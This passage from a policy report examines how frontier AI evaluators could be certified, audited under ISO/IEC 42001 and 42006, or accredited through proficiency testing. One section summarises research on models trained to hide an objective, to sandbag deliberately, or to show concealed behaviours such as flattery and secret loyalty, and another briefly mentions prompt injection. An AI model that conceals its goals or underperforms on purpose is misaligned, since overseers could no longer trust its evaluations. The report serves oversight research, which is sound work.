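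A case in the same article shows why this principle is harder to apply to elicitation. Anthropic commissioned tests from the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. To stay impartial, the testers told Anthropic little about their methods. After seeing the results, Anthropic realised that sharing more information earlier would have helped the testers find worrying behaviour. A code of conduct for evaluators would therefore need to allow technical help from the developer while protecting the evaluators' conclusions.

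For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, a broad term for checking whether AI systems and their developers can be trusted. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two research and advocacy groups, ran the study jointly. The interviewees agreed that the work requires three kinds of expertise: technical knowledge, law and policy, and risk management. They thought hardly anyone would have all three in depth, and preferred a team of specialists to a generalist with shallow knowledge of each.

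The interviewees broadly supported certification but disagreed about who should provide it. People from several organisations suggested that their own was best placed to lead on standards. Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is no "silver bullet" and recommend splitting it into modules, so that an evaluator could be certified in elicitation or biological threats without needing both. Evaluators would still have to work well as a team, which the modules would not test.

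The study's 15 interviews show what practitioners think, but they can't show whether certificates improve their work. One interviewee estimated that the methods for evaluating agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. If that is roughly right, an exam built on a job analysis of chatbot testing would have missed most of the job once agents arrived.

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government also favoured certifying or registering individuals, and the consortium that followed in 2026 is writing a skills framework first. This order is sensible because the framework serves much the same purpose as the analysis that ISO/IEC 17024 requires. But the consortium has a year for this work, so an exam based on it is unlikely before the second half of 2027. The consortium will also have to decide whether "AI assurance" is one job, since a framework broad enough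 to include both policy auditors and people who build cyber ranges would contain little detail about either.

### What a certificate could achieve

The best argument for a written exam is that evaluators and benchmark designers make basic mistakes, such as tuning and scoring a model on the same tasks or comparing results without any measure of uncertainty. An exam could inexpensively test whether candidates know to avoid these mistakes. Job knowledge tests also predict job performance about as well as work samples do, at least in established occupations.

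A certificate could help buyers too. METR can judge applicants because its staff do the same work, but a small AI company or a regulator may have nobody who can. A certificate is useful to them only if they know what it covers. PECB's *Certified Artificial Intelligence Manager* (2026), a handbook from a certification company, distinguishes people who are "certified" under ISO/IEC 17024 from "certificate holders", who have completed a certificate programme under a different standard. Buyers could easily confuse the two, but it would be a worse mistake to assume that an AI audit certificate qualifies someone to test whether a model can help make a nerve agent.

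NTIA warned that strict credentials could limit the supply of evaluators. It suggests that openness about methods and goals may be the most important check on quality, whether or not evaluators hold credentials. Readers with enough expertise can judge an evaluation directly if they can see the token limit, the number of attempts and the harness. But many buyers lack that expertise, and much of the work on dangerous capabilities is secret.

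Certificates can also help people enter the field. ForHumanity advertises free training and an exam that anyone can take, which could benefit people without a degree or contacts at an AI company. ISACA requires an earlier qualification, which makes entry harder for them. Whether a certificate leads to a job depends on employers, and METR did not ask for one when it advertised for people to run evaluations.

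### The case against written exams

Written questions about frontier models go out of date quickly. Since launching its certificate, the IAPP has cut the syllabus from seven subject areas to four, according to its *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*. The change was partly meant to tidy up overlapping topics, but it shows that a certifier can change an exam faster than standards bodies usually produce a standard. Even annual revision might be too slow for questions about what models can do, so a written exam could concentrate on statistics and experimental design.

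Written exams also miss skills that people show only in practice. A candidate may correctly answer that evaluators should read transcripts, but fail to notice when reading one that a command never ran. Multiple-choice questions make this worse because they list the right answer among the options, whereas OpenAI's staff had no list of possible faults in the harness to choose from.

The newest objection to such exams is that AI models can pass them. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated US bar exam, and models have since outscored most expert virologists on questions in the virologists' own specialisms. Multiple-choice questions about AI governance are unlikely to be harder. Models also make cheating easier, especially when candidates take the exam at home, although supervision and identity checks reduce the risk.

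Even if nobody cheats, a closed-book exam tests candidates without the AI models they would use every day. But METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident showed that people still have to know enough to catch a model's mistakes, so the knowledge is useful even when a model can pass the exam. An exam should therefore test whether candidates can find errors in a model's work as well as whether they can do the work themselves.

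### A practical exam on a live model

A practical exam could address several of these objections. A candidate might get a model, a harness with some hidden faults, a set of practice tasks and a fixed token budget. They would have a day to improve the model's performance and write a report. Examiners would then run the candidate's harness on tasks the candidate had not seen. Candidates could use AI tools, as they would at work, and would have to explain their decisions in an interview afterwards. The ISO draft allows practical and oral exams as well as written ones.

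Choosing a model for the examination is difficult. A company can change or withdraw a model that it hosts, which would make results hard to compare from year to year. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, avoids this but gradually falls behind the models that evaluators test at work. The examiners also need to know the model's full ability. One solution is METR's idea of a password-locked model, which hides an ability unless the prompt includes a password that the examiners can use to measure it. But recovering a deliberately hidden ability may not require the same skill as eliciting an ordinary one.

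Chance would affect the marks. Suppose the pass mark is 60%, and a candidate's harness gives the model a 65% chance of solving each task. With 50 independent tasks, this candidate would fail almost one time in five through bad luck. Reducing the failure rate to one in twenty would take about 230 tasks.

The 230 runs would cost $2,300 at $10 each, the average in the cyber tests by AISI and Irregular. If each candidate needed another 230 runs for practice, and two examiners each spent a day marking at $800 a day, the total would be $6,200 per candidate, about ten times ISACA's fee for non-members. If writing new tasks cost $500,000 a year and 100 people took the exam each year, each would have to pay another $5,000.

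For an employer that pays as well as METR does, $11,200 is a small price for better evidence about a candidate. For a student it would be prohibitive, so the exam would keep students out of the field unless someone subsidised it. Examiners' time may be scarcer than money, because marking takes skilled evaluators away from testing models. Using a smaller model and cheaper tasks would lower the cost but make the exam less like the job.

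Certifiers would also need to show that the exam measures skill. They could give it to experienced evaluators and to machine-learning engineers who have never evaluated a frontier model, then set the pass mark where it best separates the two groups. To do this, they would need to know beforehand who the good evaluators are, which at present means relying on reputation. They might also find that newcomers with a coding agent match the experienced evaluators, much as an off-the-shelf agent matched a far more elaborate harness in Palisade's hacking contest. In that case, the exam would be measuring something that no longer needs a certificate.

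## Management-system audits and ISO/IEC 42006

An AI company can have its AI management system certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 that sets out what such a system must contain. The system consists of the company's policies and objectives for AI and the processes it uses to achieve them. The company can earn the certificate without any of its evaluators taking an examination. A regulator or customer might take the certificate as a sign that the company tests its models well, so it matters what the auditors look at and what they need to know.

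### Who checks whom

An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, assesses certifiers. It uses ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of any kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which adds requirements specific to AI. The certifier then audits a company against ISO/IEC 42001 and decides whether to issue a certificate.

Accreditation bodies in different countries recognise one another's work through an international arrangement. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran it for management systems until 1 January 2026, when the IAF ceased operations. Its successor is Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI). Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) suggests wording for regulations that would require certifiers to be accredited "for the relevant standard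 and scope". A regulator would need to check that the arrangement covers ISO/IEC 42001. The IAF does not list the standard among its 2024 additions to the arrangement, although IAS (2025), an American accreditation body, advertises that its AI programme benefits from the arrangement.

Accreditation is voluntary, so a firm without it can still sell certificates. BSI (2025), Britain's national standards body, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI also sells accredited certification, so it gains if customers avoid its unaccredited rivals. But the warning is reasonable, because no independent body has checked whether an unaccredited certifier is competent or impartial.

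The scheme is available in several countries. ANSI, the American standards institute, reports that ANAB launched its programme in January 2024. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes the Standards Council of Canada's first accreditation, of MHM Advisory. The UK pilot has ended, and UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* invites applications. UKAS's first accreditation went to BSI, and by November 2025 BSI also had one from the Dutch accreditation body, according to BSI (2025). BSI (2026) announced a third, from ANAB, in March. India's accreditation board, NABCB, also accepts applications.

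Anthropic, a frontier developer, announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an accredited certifier, had certified its AI management system. Two months earlier, Amazon's cloud business had announced a certificate covering four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several companies. Other developers may hold certificates too. ISO/IEC 17021-1 normally requires certifiers to tell anyone who asks whether a particular certificate is still valid and what it covers.

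### From application to renewal

ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42006, and the free preview stops early in the clause on how to carry out an audit. However, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certifiers, reproduces most of the requirements in ISO/IEC 42006 and ISO/IEC 17021-1.

The company first tells the certifier which activities it wants certified and whether consultants helped it with the management system. It also prepares a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted. The certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks. A developer should therefore not be able to exclude its riskiest work, but the certifier has to judge which risks are significant.

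Stage 1 is mainly a document review. The auditors study the company's AI policy, its risk assessment and the design of its management system, and decide whether the company is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, usually on site, they interview staff, watch them work and read a sample of records. They must check that the system works and that the company "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures".

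If the auditors find a failure, they must tie it to a specific requirement and set out the evidence. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected every major failure and accept its plan for correcting any minor ones. If the certifier cannot verify the correction of a major failure within six months, it must repeat stage 2. The people who audited the company cannot decide whether to certify it.

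The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once in each of the first two years, though they need not examine the whole system. They look at complaints, changes and whether the developer has corrected earlier failures. In the third year they reassess the whole system for renewal. A developer may release several models between visits and need not tell the certifier about each one. It has to report major changes to its management system, such as a reorganisation, but it can release a much more capable model without changing its procedures.

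### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors

Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent and four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection. They also need at least a year's experience related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training that includes auditing AI management systems. In the previous five years, they must have worked under a more experienced auditor on management-system audits, either for at least ten days or on three audits.

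A METR researcher who had spent years on elicitation would still need this audit experience to become an auditor, while an information-security auditor who had worked with AI systems for a year could qualify after the training. Lead auditors normally need experience of three AI management-system audits, but until the end of 2027 three information-security audits can count instead.

Every auditor must know ISO/IEC 42001, basic AI concepts, the stages of an AI system's life, and the client's industry. The team as a whole must also understand AI law, risk and impact assessment, data quality, bias, software development, and machine-learning methods and tools. The list does not include capability elicitation or tests for dangerous capabilities. A certifier decides how deep the knowledge must be and adds criteria for each client's technical field, so a strict certifier could require experience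 with such tests.

A certifier can also add a technical expert to the team, an obvious role for an elicitation specialist. The expert may advise the auditors but cannot act as an auditor and must work under an auditor's direction. The certifier chooses experts case by case, so a team auditing a frontier developer might not include anyone who has tested a frontier model.

Auditors face stricter checks than most evaluators do. Certifiers must keep up-to-date records of everyone's qualifications, training, experience, affiliations and competence. Before an auditor can work independently, a competent observer has to watch them conduct an audit, and the certifier must repeat the observation periodically. Because the observer sees the auditor do the real job, this is good evidence that they can audit, but it is little evidence that they would recognise a badly elicited score.

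To protect their impartiality, certifiers cannot carry out internal audits for the companies they certify, or advise them on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. ISO/IEC 42006 also bars certifiers from outsourcing audits. Auditors may point out a weakness but must not recommend a specific solution. An auditor who thought a token limit was too low, for example, could question it but could not tell the developer what limit to use.

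Audit time depends largely on how many people work on AI at the company. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from a certifier, gives these figures:

| People working on AI | Auditor days if the company is an AI producer | Auditor days if it has several roles |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 17.5 |

Sensiba defines a producer as a company responsible for the full process of designing, building, testing and deploying AI products. It attributes its figures to ISO/IEC 42006, but the public cannot verify them because the standard's annex on audit time is behind a paywall and missing from NABCB's checklist. Sensiba's table stops at 175 people, and an audit of a large developer would take longer.

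Even so, an auditor who has 17.5 days to cover a company's whole AI management system and write a report will probably have time to look at only a few evaluations, and only briefly. By comparison, METR and Redwood Research spent 18 person-days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident.

### A certified developer with a weak evaluation

Suppose a developer with a valid certificate is about to release a model. Its procedure requires testers to estimate the longest cyber task the model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A risk committee can approve the release if the estimate is below four hours. The testers allow 2.5 million tokens per task, as they did for earlier models, and estimate two hours, so the committee approves the release. A month later, an outside evaluator allows 50 million tokens per task and estimates 14 hours.

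The developer is invented, but the two estimates match those that AISI published for the best models in mid-2026. The elicitation gap was large enough to reverse the committee's decision. An auditor who had examined the release before the outside result appeared would have checked it against several parts of ISO/IEC 42001:

| Part of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the auditor looks for | What the developer can show |
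|---|---|---|
| Clauses 6.1.2 and 8.2 (risk assessment) | A consistent method, and evidence that the company uses it | A written method that covers cyberattacks, and a completed assessment of the model |
| Clause 7.2 (competence) | Requirements for the people doing the work, and evidence that they meet them | Job descriptions that ask for security experience, and the testers' CVs and training records |
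| Clause 8.1 (operational control) | Evidence that the company followed its process | The test results and the committee's signed approval |
| Clause 9.1 (measurement) | A choice of what to measure, and methods that give valid results | The same tasks, token limit and scoring rule that it used for earlier models |
| Control A.6.2.4 (verification and validation) | Defined tests, with criteria for their use | A test plan and the four-hour threshold |
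| Clause 10.2 (corrective action) | Corrections to any failures that come to light | A log with no entry for this model, because nobody has noticed a problem |

The developer could pass every check because none of these provisions sets a minimum token limit or requires developers to keep raising the limit until the score stops improving. It chose its own procedure, and its records show that staff followed it. A developer with a stricter procedure would be more likely to fail. If it had promised to test until the score levelled off, but its records showed that it stopped early, the auditor could record a failure.

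An expert auditor might object that clause 9.1 calls for valid results, and that a score which was still rising when the runs stopped is not a valid estimate. This is a strong objection, but the auditor would need evidence, and the developer's records would not show that the score was still rising if it never tried a higher limit. The auditor could ask for another run, since ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not restrict auditors to interviews, observation and documents. The developer might reply that clause 9.1 concerns measuring the management system's performance and does not set a standard for each model test.

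ISO/IEC 42006 also requires auditors to determine whether the management system is effective and has achieved its objectives. If one objective is to identify dangerous capabilities before release, the system has failed to meet it. To discover this before the outside evaluator did, the auditor would have needed the elicitation skill that the developer's testers lacked.

The audit process becomes more useful after the outside result appears. The developer would have to find out why its estimate was so low and correct the cause, and the auditors would check this at their next visit. The outside evaluator could also complain to the certifier, which would have to consider whether the management system was still effective and could send auditors at short notice. These steps might improve the next evaluation, but they would come too late to prevent this release.

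### The case for management-system audits

Defenders of the scheme can fairly answer that auditors check whether an organisation manages its AI systematically, and that the standard was never meant to measure capability. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products. The company also may not put the certification mark on laboratory test reports, which arguably rules out using it on a report of model evaluations. If a buyer treats the certificate as proof that a model is safe, the fault lies with the buyer, or with a company that encouraged the mistake.

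A management-system audit can also examine how a company decides who is competent to test its models, which most customers never see. Under clause 7.2, the company must work out what skills the job needs, make sure its staff have them and keep evidence. An auditor could ask why the company thinks two years' experience in machine learning is enough, or whether anyone has tried to get higher scores from a model than its testers did. A company that can't answer may realise that it has been relying on reputation. But the company sets its own requirements, and an auditor who doesn't know what good elicitation looks like may accept low ones.

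Many recent testing failures, including the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over internet access, were also management failures. An auditor who asked who was responsible for checking the network, and when they had last checked it, might have exposed the misunderstanding.

Anthropic's experience suggests caution about this argument. It announced its certificate about a year before its earliest known incident, which happened in January 2026. If it kept the certificate, the audits did not prevent the misunderstanding with Irregular, and a certified developer can still lose control of a test. However, the auditors may never have looked at cyber evaluations, and one company's failures cannot show how many other failures the audits prevented.

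The scheme's supporters also see it as a base for more specific requirements. The Canadian pilot combined management-system audits with reviews of individual AI products. One lesson Sartoretto reports is that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general" and that certifiers in riskier settings should add testable criteria and sampling rules, as they do in food safety. A scheme for frontier developers could, for example, require them to report scores at several token limits or to have a second team try to improve each result. The auditor could then check the two-hour estimate against a specific requirement. Someone who understands elicitation would still have to write these requirements and revise them as models change.

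### What the certificate is evidence of

A valid, accredited certificate is good evidence that a developer has written policies for AI and assigned people to carry them out. It also shows that independent auditors checked a sample of the records and found that staff mostly followed the policies, and that the company corrected any major failures, as it must to keep the certificate. This is useful to know about a company whose evaluation results matter to public safety, because a developer without these practices would find it hard to repeat a good evaluation or learn from a bad one.

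The certificate is weak evidence that the developer's evaluators are skilled, and almost no evidence that a particular score is close to the best the model can achieve. It lists the activities it covers, but the audit report is normally confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether the auditors examined any cyber or biological tests, or whether any of them knew how to judge such tests.

An outside evaluator could apply for the same certificate, because ISO/IEC 42001 also applies to organisations that use AI. It would show that the evaluator manages its own AI tools responsibly. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, would give customers better evidence that the evaluator's test results are reliable.

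## Accrediting organisations by testing their performance

Laboratories that test drinking water or steel can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. The standard also works for software, and laboratories that check computer products under the Common Criteria, an international security scheme, already need this accreditation. The accreditation body looks at how a laboratory manages its work, much as a management-system auditor does, but it also asks for evidence that the laboratory's results are right.

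### What a laboratory has to show

Accreditation covers particular tests. For instance, an AI evaluator might seek accreditation for one kind of cyber range and would have to apply separately for its biology tests. The accreditation body sends assessors who know the subject to watch staff at work.

The laboratory must validate any method it has developed by showing that the method suits its purpose. It can test the method on an item whose true value it knows, deliberately vary the conditions to see how much the result changes, or compare the result with that of another method. An AI evaluator would have to do this often, because a harness that suits one model may not suit the next. Accreditation bodies can make this manageable by granting a "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory update its methods without reapplying each time.

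The laboratory also has to estimate the uncertainty of its results, accounting for every significant source of uncertainty. An evaluator who reported a standard error but ignored the effects of the prompt and the token limit would not meet this requirement.

The laboratory sets competence requirements for every job that affects its results, and authorises particular staff to do each one. It could set these requirements too low, as a company can under ISO/IEC 42001, but in laboratory accreditation an expert assessor has a chance to notice. Frontier evaluation has few such experts, and most of them work for the organisations that would apply for accreditation.

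Finally, the laboratory must compare its results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist. This can reveal wrong results even when the laboratory's paperwork is good.

### How proficiency testing works

The usual form of comparison is proficiency testing, and ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisations that provide it. The provider prepares a batch of test items, checks that they are alike and will not change during the round, and sends them to the laboratories. Each laboratory uses its normal method and reports by a deadline without seeing the others' results. The provider then scores each result:

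z = (x − X)/σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value, and σ is the spread that the provider considers acceptable among competent laboratories. If the reference value for a model's success rate is 62%, the spread is 5 percentage points and a laboratory reports 48%, then

z = (48 − 62)/5 = −2.8

By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. A score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and at 3 or more in either direction the laboratory has to find the cause and correct it. This laboratory's score of −2.8 is only a warning, but it should still investigate. If competent laboratories' results follow a normal distribution with this spread, one of them would score −2.8 or lower only about once in 400 rounds. Two warnings in successive rounds are usually treated like a score of 3.

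### When every laboratory is wrong in the same direction

The calculation is only as good as X. Providers can obtain it in several ways, and each has a weakness when the item is an AI model:

| Source of the reference value | Equivalent for an AI model | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How the provider made the item, such as a known amount of lead added to water | A model trained to have a known hidden ability or objective | May differ from abilities and objectives that arise naturally |
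| Measurement by one reference laboratory | A strong team with plenty of time and money | The team may still miss the model's best performance |
| Agreement among chosen experts | Several strong teams | They may share a blind spot |
| Average of the participants' results | The same | Too low if most participants elicit poorly |

Chemists often use the participants' average, because some laboratories read too high and others too low, and their errors partly cancel out. Elicitation errors mostly push a model's score down, so they don't cancel.

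Suppose five laboratories report 58%, 60%, 62%, 64% and 66%, and the provider uses their average, 62%, as the reference value. A sixth laboratory notices that everyone's harness deletes the model's reasoning, fixes its own, and gets 80%. Its z-score is (80 − 62)/5 = 3.6, so the provider tells it to look for a mistake in its work, even though it is the only laboratory that fixed the fault.

The provider could instead use the highest score that a second team can reproduce, after checking that the model did not cheat and that nobody tuned the harness on the scored tasks. With X at 80%, four of the first five laboratories would fall outside the action limit, and the fifth would score −2.8. The 80% figure is a better reference value, but nobody would have known that 62% was too low if the sixth laboratory had not entered.

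### The international network's joint tests

The closest thing to a comparison between AI testing laboratories is a series of joint exercises by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, and the network published the results (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

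One test, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The American team measured a score of 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how the software extracted the model's answers and to limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

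On its own, 89.9% would have looked plausible. Singapore's staff had reason to doubt it only because two other teams had tested the same model. The main argument for comparing laboratories is that it can reveal doubtful results like this one.

The second test, SQuAD2.0, measures reading comprehension and includes questions that have no answer. This time the institutes chose their own prompts:

| Institute | Approach | Score |
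|---|---|---|
| United States | Step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions and extra time spent on the prompt | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| UK | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 ± 0.4 |

The gap of 9.4 points between the American and British scores is more than 20 times the uncertainty stated for either. Those uncertainties evidently left out the effect of the prompt, which ISO/IEC 17025 would require an evaluator to account for unless it limited the claim to one prompt. The average of the three scores is 77.8, and the American score is slightly further from it than the British one. Scoring against the average would therefore have marked down the American team, which tried hardest, slightly more than the British team, which scored lowest. Some of the American gain may have come from prompts that suited the test's marking rather than from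 better reading, so even here the highest score may not be the best reference value.

These results suggest that a proficiency scheme needs two kinds of round. In one, the provider fixes the prompt, harness and token limit, and the scores show whether laboratories can run a test correctly. In the other, laboratories choose these settings themselves, and the scores show how well they elicit a model's capabilities. Later guidance for evaluators from the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, supports this division. The network recommends always marking answers in the same way, but says prompts and settings may have to differ between models when the aim is to find out what each can do.

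Laboratories' marking also needs checking. The second exercise, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages. Singapore ran all the tests, Australia and Japan repeated one language each with the same settings, and institutes judged the answers in the languages they knew. A language model also judged the answers, and it disagreed with the human verdicts on 18.9% of the Japanese ones. Human annotators also differed from each other. In some cases, a model accidentally repeated a password from its prompt, which the annotator for Chinese counted as a successful attack and the annotator for English did not. A provider could test marking cheaply by sending every laboratory the same transcripts to mark.

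The third exercise covered agents. In its cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models using a common baseline (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The baseline set a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and gave the models the same tools. Each institute then varied different settings. The analysis compares settings rather than institutes, so it cannot show which institute was best at testing.

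Most of the changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit and using new prompts each added almost no successes. Higher temperatures clearly hurt Model E, although the report's closing list of findings names the other model by mistake. Both models were weak by frontier standards, so the result gives little reason to think token limits don't matter for stronger ones.

A proficiency test built on faulty tasks would partly measure the provider's mistakes. In the exercise, signs of faults in the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts at one benchmark and 40% of the other model's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. The percentages come from a keyword search, so they are approximate, and a better model might have worked around many of the faults.

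### Models with something planted in them

A provider that builds the answer into a model does not have to rely on anyone's measurement. To test elicitation, it can use a password-locked model. The provider measures the model's score with the password, and the laboratories have to get as close to that score as they can without the password.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore a locked model's full ability. A laboratory that knows this technique could do very well on a test that uses locked models, but it might still do badly with an ordinary model whose low score comes from a missing tool or a small token budget.

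Anthropic instead planted an objective in a model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained it to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, including by exploiting the programs' faults. They first trained it on invented documents describing these faults, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of the faults and trained it to conceal its objective. The model also exploited faults that were described only in the documents.

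Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing what the objective was. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour and used interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns inside the model. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

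The experiment is good evidence that skilled people with full access can find a planted objective. It is weaker evidence about the value of access, because only one team went without it and that team may have differed in other ways. Even three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29% (the lower bound of the exact 95% confidence interval). The teams also knew that something had been planted in the model. A proficiency test would need to include some models with nothing planted in them, to catch laboratories that raise false alarms.

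Later work has added more models and some harder cases. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of investigations, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country.

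AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the problem of a model that hides what it can do. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones but could not do so reliably. Further training, even on a single correct demonstration of the task, consistently restored the hidden ability. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

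It is uncertain how closely these models resemble real ones. Marks and colleagues' model learned about its objective from documents, which left traces that the teams could search for. A similar objective that developed by chance during training might leave no such traces. In *AuditBench*, models that learned their behaviour from documents were easier to catch than models that learned it from examples. A laboratory's score would therefore depend on the provider's method of planting the behaviour as well as on the laboratory's skill, and laboratories might learn to recognise that method. Failure to find a crudely planted objective would count against a laboratory more strongly than success would show that it could find an objective nobody had planted.

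### CREST's accreditation for firms that test AI

CREST, an international non-profit body that accredits cybersecurity firms, introduced two AI schemes in 2026 that are easy to confuse. The first covers firms that use AI in penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. A firm could earn this accreditation without having tested an AI model. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST on 28 July, explains that applicants must meet new requirements for governing and overseeing their use of AI. More than 50 CREST members had begun the process by then. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names the first ten firms to succeed.

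The second scheme, Security Testing of AI, is for firms that test AI systems. CREST launched it in August (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). It covers applications, products and business processes that use generative AI. IoT Insider reports that buyers can use it to judge a firm's technical expertise, testing methods and governance. Weaknesses in AI systems include prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text the model reads, and tampering with the documents a system retrieves. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* points out that ordinary penetration testers may never have encountered these.

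The scheme is an advance for a bank that wants someone to attack its chatbot. It assesses the testing firm, so unlike an individual's certificate, it can take account of a whole team. But finding a chatbot's weaknesses is a different skill from measuring what the underlying model can do.

CREST also uses "accreditation" differently from a national body such as UKAS. CREST sets its own standards and accredits its own members, so it has some interest in attracting applicants, but also in protecting its reputation. Simpson describes requirements that CREST can assess independently and does not mention a blind performance test. CREST would be well placed to add one, and could give every applicant the same AI application with a dozen planted weaknesses and count how many each one found. The reference value would be much more certain than one for a model's best score, because CREST would know about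 every planted weakness, though applicants might also find others.

### Whether blind tests could become routine

The small number of evaluators is a serious difficulty if the provider relies on their average. Suppose it calculates both X and σ from the results of n laboratories. The largest z-score any of them can then get is

(n − 1)/√n

With five laboratories, the maximum z-score is about 1.8, because an extreme result shifts the average towards itself and widens the spread. Even a very large error therefore cannot trigger a warning. A warning requires at least six laboratories, and an action signal requires at least 11.

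Providers can reduce this problem with statistics that give less weight to extreme results, but an average from only a few laboratories is still uncertain. ISO 13528, the companion standard on statistics, estimates this uncertainty as u = 1.25s/√n, where s is the spread of the results and n is the number of laboratories. With a spread of 5 points and five laboratories, u is 2.8 points. To account for this uncertainty, the provider should divide each laboratory's difference from the reference value by √(σ² + u²) instead of σ, which changes the score of the laboratory that reported 48% from −2.8 to −2.4. The standard treats the uncertainty as negligible only when it is below 0.3σ, which here would take 18 laboratories. It would be hard to find that many evaluators who test for the same danger.

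A provider can score even a single laboratory if it knows X from how it built the model and sets σ in advance. This is a strong reason to prefer models built by the provider, even though they are artificial. Anonymity would still be difficult with few participants, since evaluators could probably guess who produced each of five coded results.

Each laboratory also has to attempt each task enough times to limit the effect of luck on its score. All the laboratories would use the same tasks, so differences in difficulty between tasks would not matter. If the chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across 100 tasks, one attempt at each gives a score that varies by about 4 points from luck alone, almost as much as the whole acceptable spread. Eight attempts at each task would reduce this to about 1.4 points. At $10 a run, the average in AISI and Irregular's cyber tests, the 800 runs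 would cost $8,000, which most evaluators could afford.

Tests for hidden objectives take much more staff time. To show with 95% confidence that it finds more than 80% of them, a laboratory would have to find the objective in 14 models out of 14. At three days per model, that would take a team 42 days, plus time for any models with nothing planted. Such tests could identify very weak laboratories but not rank good ones.

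Regular rounds could probably keep up with the field better than a fixed examination. Each round uses a new item, which has to stay secret and relevant for only a few weeks. The network published reports on three exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, with large teams but no permanent scheme. A provider could run two rounds a year with recent open-weight models and change the tasks as models improve. These models would trail the frontier somewhat, so a good result would not prove that a laboratory could handle the newest systems. The harder job would be to establish a trustworthy reference value for each round.

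If the scheme used frontier models, AI companies would have to help, because outsiders cannot retrain the models. But a company should not also score the evaluators who might later criticise it. ISO/IEC 17043 sensibly lets a provider have someone else make the test items but requires it to plan the scheme and judge the results itself. A company could therefore build the altered model, and an independent provider could choose the tasks and keep the answers. AISI has the expertise to be that provider, but it would then need someone else to score its own entry. A national measurement institute that does not evaluate frontier models would have less of a conflict of interest, but it would have more to learn about evaluating them.

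Testing laboratories may work harder when they know they are being assessed than they do for a customer. To avoid this, a company could send an evaluator an altered model as an ordinary pre-release job and reveal afterwards that it was a test. Evaluators would have to agree in advance that this might happen. The test would also occupy a team of scarce evaluators for several days on a model that nobody intended to release.

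## What licensing and examinations have done in other fields

No scheme for licensing, certifying or accrediting frontier evaluators has run long enough to show whether it improves their work. Older professions have longer records, and researchers have studied people who inspect factories, measure pollution and audit company accounts. They have found that an auditor's report depends on both the auditor's skill and who pays for the report.

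### Training and experience in factory audits

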